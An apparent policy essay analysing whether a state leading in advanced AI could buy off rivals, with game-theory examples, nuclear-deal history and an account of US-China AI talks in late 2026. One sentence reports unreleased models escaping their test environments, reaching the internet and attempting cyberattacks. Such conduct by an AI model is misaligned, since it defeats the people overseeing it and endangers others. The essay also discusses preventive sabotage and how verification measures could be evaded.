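Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement relied on each side being able to respond to the other. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. In return, the United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. President Obama had never submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easy for Trump to leave.

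The enforcement rules were lopsided. The automatic return of UN sanctions, described in the previous section, threatened only Iran, and the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving. Iran's only remedy was to resume the nuclear work it had stopped. It did so step by step from 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

This gave Iran something to bargain with but did not make it safe. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in September Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions. According to The Ideas Letter, the Trump administration later failed to bring about regime change and gave Iran just cause to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Iran's geography thus gave it a way to retaliate that it had not traded away in 2015.

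### How far the cases reach

In all of these cases, the weaker side still had some way to retaliate. In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. Even Libya, the weakest of the states that made a deal, could have restarted its programme in the years before the uprising. A decisive advantage would make it safer for the leader to break a promise than it was in any of these cases, which suggests that they make such promises look more trustworthy than they would be. But abundance would also make promises of money cheaper to keep, so states that abandoned deals because they resented paying are a poor guide to how a leader would act if it hardly noticed the payment.

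Familiar cases overstate how often strong states break such deals, because people remember the betrayals better than the successes. Suppose strong states had made 20 such deals and broken four. If everyone remembered all four failures but only one of the 16 successes, four out of five familiar cases would be betrayals, although the true rate was one in five. Kazakhstan is one of the forgotten successes. It received the same assurances as Ukraine in 1994, gave up about 1,400 strategic warheads, and has not been invaded.

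Refused offers also distort the record. States tend to sign when they believe a promise, so the deals that exist probably come from strong states that were more trustworthy, or at least seemed so. Nobody can observe what the United States would have done with its bombs if Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan. For this reason, Zaidi and Dafoe treat that episode as a single observation and advise learning from how officials reasoned instead of from the outcome. They also point out that inspectors can detect nuclear work more easily than AI work. And a country gains little from more warheads once it can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

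None of these cases tests the buy-off argument's central claim, that expecting a later settlement would weaken rivals' threats of punishment. No rival had credibly threatened to punish the United States for acquiring the atomic bomb. The cases are evidence only about whether a weaker state would accept an offer and whether the stronger one would honour it.

What happened to Ukraine, Libya and the Iranian agreement may matter more for its effect on future rivals than as evidence. In the earlier example, the rival's threat deterred both honest and dishonest leaders once the rival put the chance of honesty below 50%. These cases could lower a rival's estimate from 60% to below 50%. Past betrayals by strong states, even those in which the leader had no part, would then make the rival's threat more credible.

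## Making the offer before the breakthrough

A rival that expects the leader to underpay it or cheat it later can launch a preventive attack while the bid is still under way. In the running example, the rival expects to end at −50 whether it takes the leader's 30 or retaliates. Suppose that it would lose 20 by attacking the leader's data centres, and that the attack would have an even chance of stopping the bid for good. If the attack failed, the rival would still lose 50 from the bid. Its average loss from attacking is therefore 20 + (0.5 × 50), or 45, compared with 50 from waiting, so it would rather attack.

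The leader could prevent this by promising the rival 40 in advance. If the rival believed the promise, it would expect to end at −40 and would have no reason to attack. The leader would still keep 20 of its gain of 60.

Before the breakthrough, the rival's loss from the bid, H, matters again because it is not yet sunk. If H were 800 instead of 80, with r and c unchanged, the leader would have to promise 395 to prevent an attack, but only 30 afterwards.

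The promise also has to grow with s, the attack's chance of success. A rival that attacks ends up at −20 − 50(1 − s) on average, and one that trusts a promise of p ends up at −80 + p. The leader therefore has to promise at least 10 + 50s, and never less than the 30 it would have to give after the bid anyway.

| Chance that an attack stops the bid | Rival's result if it attacks | Smallest promise that prevents the attack | Leader's result if it bids and pays |
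|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −57.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 40% | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | −45 | 35 | 25 |
| 80% | −30 | 50 | 10 |
| 100% | −20 | 60 | 0 |

If an attack has less than a 40% chance of success, the rival would rather wait, so an advance promise adds nothing. But if the rival feared that the leader would disable its weapons before sharing the benefits, it would expect an outcome worth −80, and an attack would be worth trying if its chance of success were above 25%.

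The leader would still have to back its promise with escrow or something similar, because a promise of 40 is useless if the leader would later honour only 20 of it.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect an attack. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, an adversary would see the project as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman find only three reasons an adversary might not attack: it does not realise what is at stake, it does not know about the project, or it thinks it can win the race itself. They think a project of the required size probably could not be kept secret.

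Katzke and Futerman think a state could rationally gamble on a limited attack rather than accept a permanent loss of security. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead. The gamble is that the United States would not reply with an all-out nuclear strike.

They also define a decisive advantage more strictly than the buy-off argument does. In their view, a state that can still be deterred after building superintelligence does not have a decisive military advantage. If the leader did gain such an advantage, a rival would have nothing left to bargain with, so the leader would have to buy it off before the breakthrough.

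Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI. They think such a war is particularly plausible if a state will not or cannot credibly commit in advance to not using AGI to dominate its adversaries. On this view, a credible promise reduces the risk of war even if it includes no money.

In other accounts, the danger depends more on what governments believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply it to AGI. They ask whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others, so the leading state could be the attacker. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work for RAND finds that the race makes war more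 likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world might also give those governments a reason to attack.

The same dilemma affects advance offers. A government that doubts AI will be decisive has little reason to attack, but also little reason to negotiate over a share of the results. By the time it takes an offer seriously, it may also be considering an attack.

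History gives some support to the view that an open attack is unlikely. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, even while it had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union did not attack American work on missile defence in the 1980s. But neither project threatened to give its owner lasting control over everyone else, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would.

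Covert sabotage between nuclear powers is easier to imagine than open war. If launching a cyberattack reduced the rival's payoff by only 5 instead of 20, it would be worth trying with any chance of success above 10%. An advance offer might therefore do more to prevent sabotage than to prevent open war, because open war is already less likely.

### When both sides can gain from a bid

A rival that accepts 40 is better off than if it had attacked, but it is still much worse off than if the leader had never bid. For both states to do better than they would without a bid, the payment has to be more than the rival's loss and less than the leader's gain. That is possible only if

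G > H

In the running example, G is 60 and H is 80. The bid leaves the two states 20 worse off between them, and no payment can change that total.

AI might produce enough new wealth to reverse this. If cures, cheap energy and faster growth raised the leader's gain to 120, it could pay its rival 100, and each would end up 20 better off. Abundance could also cut the cost of payments to a tenth of their value to the rival, as in the earlier example, so the leader could cover the rival's whole loss of 80 by giving up 8. The leader would then have to compare G with the cost of compensating the rival, which could be far less than H.

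Neither possibility helps if most of H is lost independence that the rival would not sell. The leader would then do better to drop the part of its bid that does the most harm. Suppose the power to dictate to the rival, worth 25 to the leader as before, accounts for 50 of the rival's loss. If the leader gave up that power, it would still gain 35, and the rival would lose 30. A payment of 32 would then leave both slightly better off than if nobody had built the technology.

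Such an agreement would no longer buy off a would-be punisher, because the leader would not have a decisive advantage. Supporters and opponents of advance deals can misunderstand each other because they have different agreements in mind. An agreement to develop AI without domination may well benefit everyone, but one that compensates rivals for accepting domination has to meet a much harder condition.

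### Proposals to share early

Aschenbrenner's deal would have to come after an American victory was clear but before any last-ditch attack, which may leave little time. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for a rival to hold back, and one is that it still thinks it can win. To make the offer attractive, the leader would have to convince the rival that it can't. For a time, the rival might be sure of losing and still able to attack, but have no reason yet to trust the offer.

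Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more gradual approach in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the benefits than competing. Katzke and Futerman object that this gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. They cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting version of the dominance that the United States and its allies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

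Amodei's order of offers lets the coalition give away little, because it could defeat an embargo by winning over one or two of the countries the embargo depended on. But the main rival would then have less to bargain with. Suppose that losing its partners reduced what the rival could gain by retaliating from 50 to 40. It would then expect to end at −60, and it would attack if its chance of success was above one in three, instead of two in five. To avoid an attack, the coalition would have to make its main rival a good offer early, whereas in Amodei's plan everybody else gets an offer first.

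Amodei has since become more worried about speed. Goldstein and Salib report in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that by early October 2026, he and the leaders of OpenAI and xAI had called for slowing down frontier AI development. The calls followed incidents in which powerful unreleased models escaped from their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A slower pace would give governments more time to negotiate, but also give a rival more time to prepare an attack.

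States could instead agree, before anyone deploys advanced AI, on how anyone may use it. The agreement might forbid deployment until the developer could show that the system did what its designers intended, and it might list permitted uses. Most governments would probably accept medical research and clean energy, and few would accept a system built to spread one country's ideology. Physics research is harder to classify because it could lead to new energy sources or new weapons. Even a system for deflecting asteroids could have military uses.

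An agreement on uses works by reducing the rival's loss, H, so it may need little or no money. If it lowered H from 80 to 60 and nothing else changed, the rival would expect −30 from retaliating and −35 from an attack with an even chance of success, so it would wait.

It is hard to check that the leader keeps to the permitted uses. The leader could let its rival inspect training data, for example to confirm that a system had not practised thousands of war games, or it could give notice of large training runs. Chips might also require permission from both countries before running certain programs, much as some nuclear weapons require codes from two people. All these measures depend on the leader having no secret data centres, and they would be of little use if it could complete a bid before its rival noticed a violation.

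### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

States may find it easiest to agree on shares while each thinks it could end up either giving or receiving one. In 1946 the United States already had the atomic bomb when it offered to share control, so everyone knew which country was giving something up. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a winner would share power, which is a reason to settle the terms before there is a winner.

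Suppose two states are equally likely to become the leader. The leader will pay the other state 30 and end at 30, while the other will end at −50, so each state expects to lose 10. Raising the payment to 40 would not change this expected loss, since each state is as likely to make the payment as to receive it. Agreeing to share is still worthwhile if it prevents an attack, or if each unit matters more to the loser than to the winner.

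We can estimate how much the second effect could be worth using the logarithmic measure of wealth from Drexler's argument. Suppose two states are equally likely to win, the world's resources grow a thousandfold, and without an agreement the winner would take 90% of them. Each state's average gain would then be 6.4 on this scale. If they agreed beforehand to split the total equally, each would be certain to gain 6.9. The difference is worth as much to each state as being two-thirds richer.

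In the running example, both states would gain even more by agreeing not to bid, since each would then get 0 instead of −10. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it thinks the other will.

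Whether they are right depends partly on how sure each state is of winning. A state with a chance q of leading expects 30q − 50(1 − q) from a race, which is above zero when q is above 62.5%. A state that sees itself well ahead would therefore refuse to give up bidding. Overconfidence could lead both sides to refuse, because each government could believe it has a 65% chance of winning.

Waiting makes a deal harder to reach, because a state becomes less willing to agree to mutual restraint or equal shares as it pulls ahead. But if states agree early, the one that turns out to be ahead will later want to leave. The terms of an early agreement might also be too vague to enforce, since nobody yet knows what AI will be able to do or how much it will be worth.

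### Whether promised shares encourage a bid

An advance promise can make a bid more likely by making it safer. Suppose the preventive attack in the example would do 40 units of damage to the leader. Without a promise, the leader expects to be attacked if it bids. It would still have an even chance of succeeding and ending up with 30 after the later payment, so its expected result is 15 − 40 = −25, and it does not bid. If the rival believes a promise of 40, the leader bids and gains 20, while the rival ends up at −40 instead of 0.

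The same buy-off problem arises before the breakthrough. Once the leader has begun its bid, the rival prefers the promise of shared benefits to carrying out the attack whose threat would have deterred the leader.

But shares also make losing less terrible and winning less valuable. With a payment of 30, the winner ends at 30 and the loser at −50, a difference of 80. A payment of 40 reduces the difference to 60, and a payment of 60 reduces it to 20. A government that could raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, perhaps by skipping safety tests, would gain 8 with a payment of 30 but only 2 with a payment of 60.

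A payoff matrix from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can illustrate this reply. They use it to describe how supporters of racing see the contest, and they caution against putting much weight on the exact numbers. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

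Now suppose that any state that wins by racing alone must hand over 1.5. It would keep 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both states held back. Racing would still be better if the other state raced, because it would get 2 by racing and only 1.5 by holding back. The shared benefits have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which two states that trust each other can both hold back. If the winner had to hand over more than 2, holding back would be better whatever the other state did.

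The objection assumes that, without a promise, fear of an attack would keep every state from bidding, so promised shares would remove a useful restraint. The reply assumes that states would race anyway, in which case the shares make the race less intense. The less likely an attack is, the stronger the case for promising generous shares. In the running example, a promise of exactly 35 or 40 is enough to prevent an attack but too small to deter a bid. A promise of more than 60 would leave the leader with nothing to gain from bidding, so a state that sincerely wanted to reassure its rivals could offer that much and never have to hand it over.

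### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI safety in 2026 after a two-year break. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government still called it AI in its announcement, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

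US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and let both sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

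Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement reduces the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake, but it does little to reassure a rival that fears domination, because a human could still order an attack planned by AI.

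Trump also told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Advanced AI may outlast both leaders, so a promise that depends on their staying in power is a poor guarantee. Their earlier meetings had produced ordinary trade concessions: a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce until 10 January 2027. They expected to meet again in Miami in December. Neither government has publicly offered the other a share of what advanced AI might produce.

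*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The state magazine Beijing Review asked in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) whether the leading powers could compete without their rivalry turning into domination. Thorbecke argues that the two governments should keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, so that catastrophic risks do not become bargaining chips. A buy-off would link the two by offering economic benefits in return for accepting a military risk.

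American policy on chips gives China more reason to worry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended keeping a technological lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, and predicts something in between. Under a transactional approach, the United States could give China chips in advance, but this would shrink the American lead. Strict controls would protect the lead and leave the United States with more to offer later, but would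 also make China more pessimistic about its prospects without a deal.

Goldstein and Salib think the United States needs both an offer and a threat. They argue that China will not agree to slow its AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

The running example shows how such a threat could work and how it could backfire. Suppose China gives itself a 20% chance of leading, so it expects −34 on average from continuing the race. It would reject a deal that fixed it in second place at −50, and it would reject the advance promise of 40, which would leave it at −40. If throttling cut its chance of leading to 5%, it would expect −46 from the race and accept the promise. But a preventive attack would leave it at −45, so if the United States throttled China without making an offer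 China believed, China would do slightly better by attacking than by racing.
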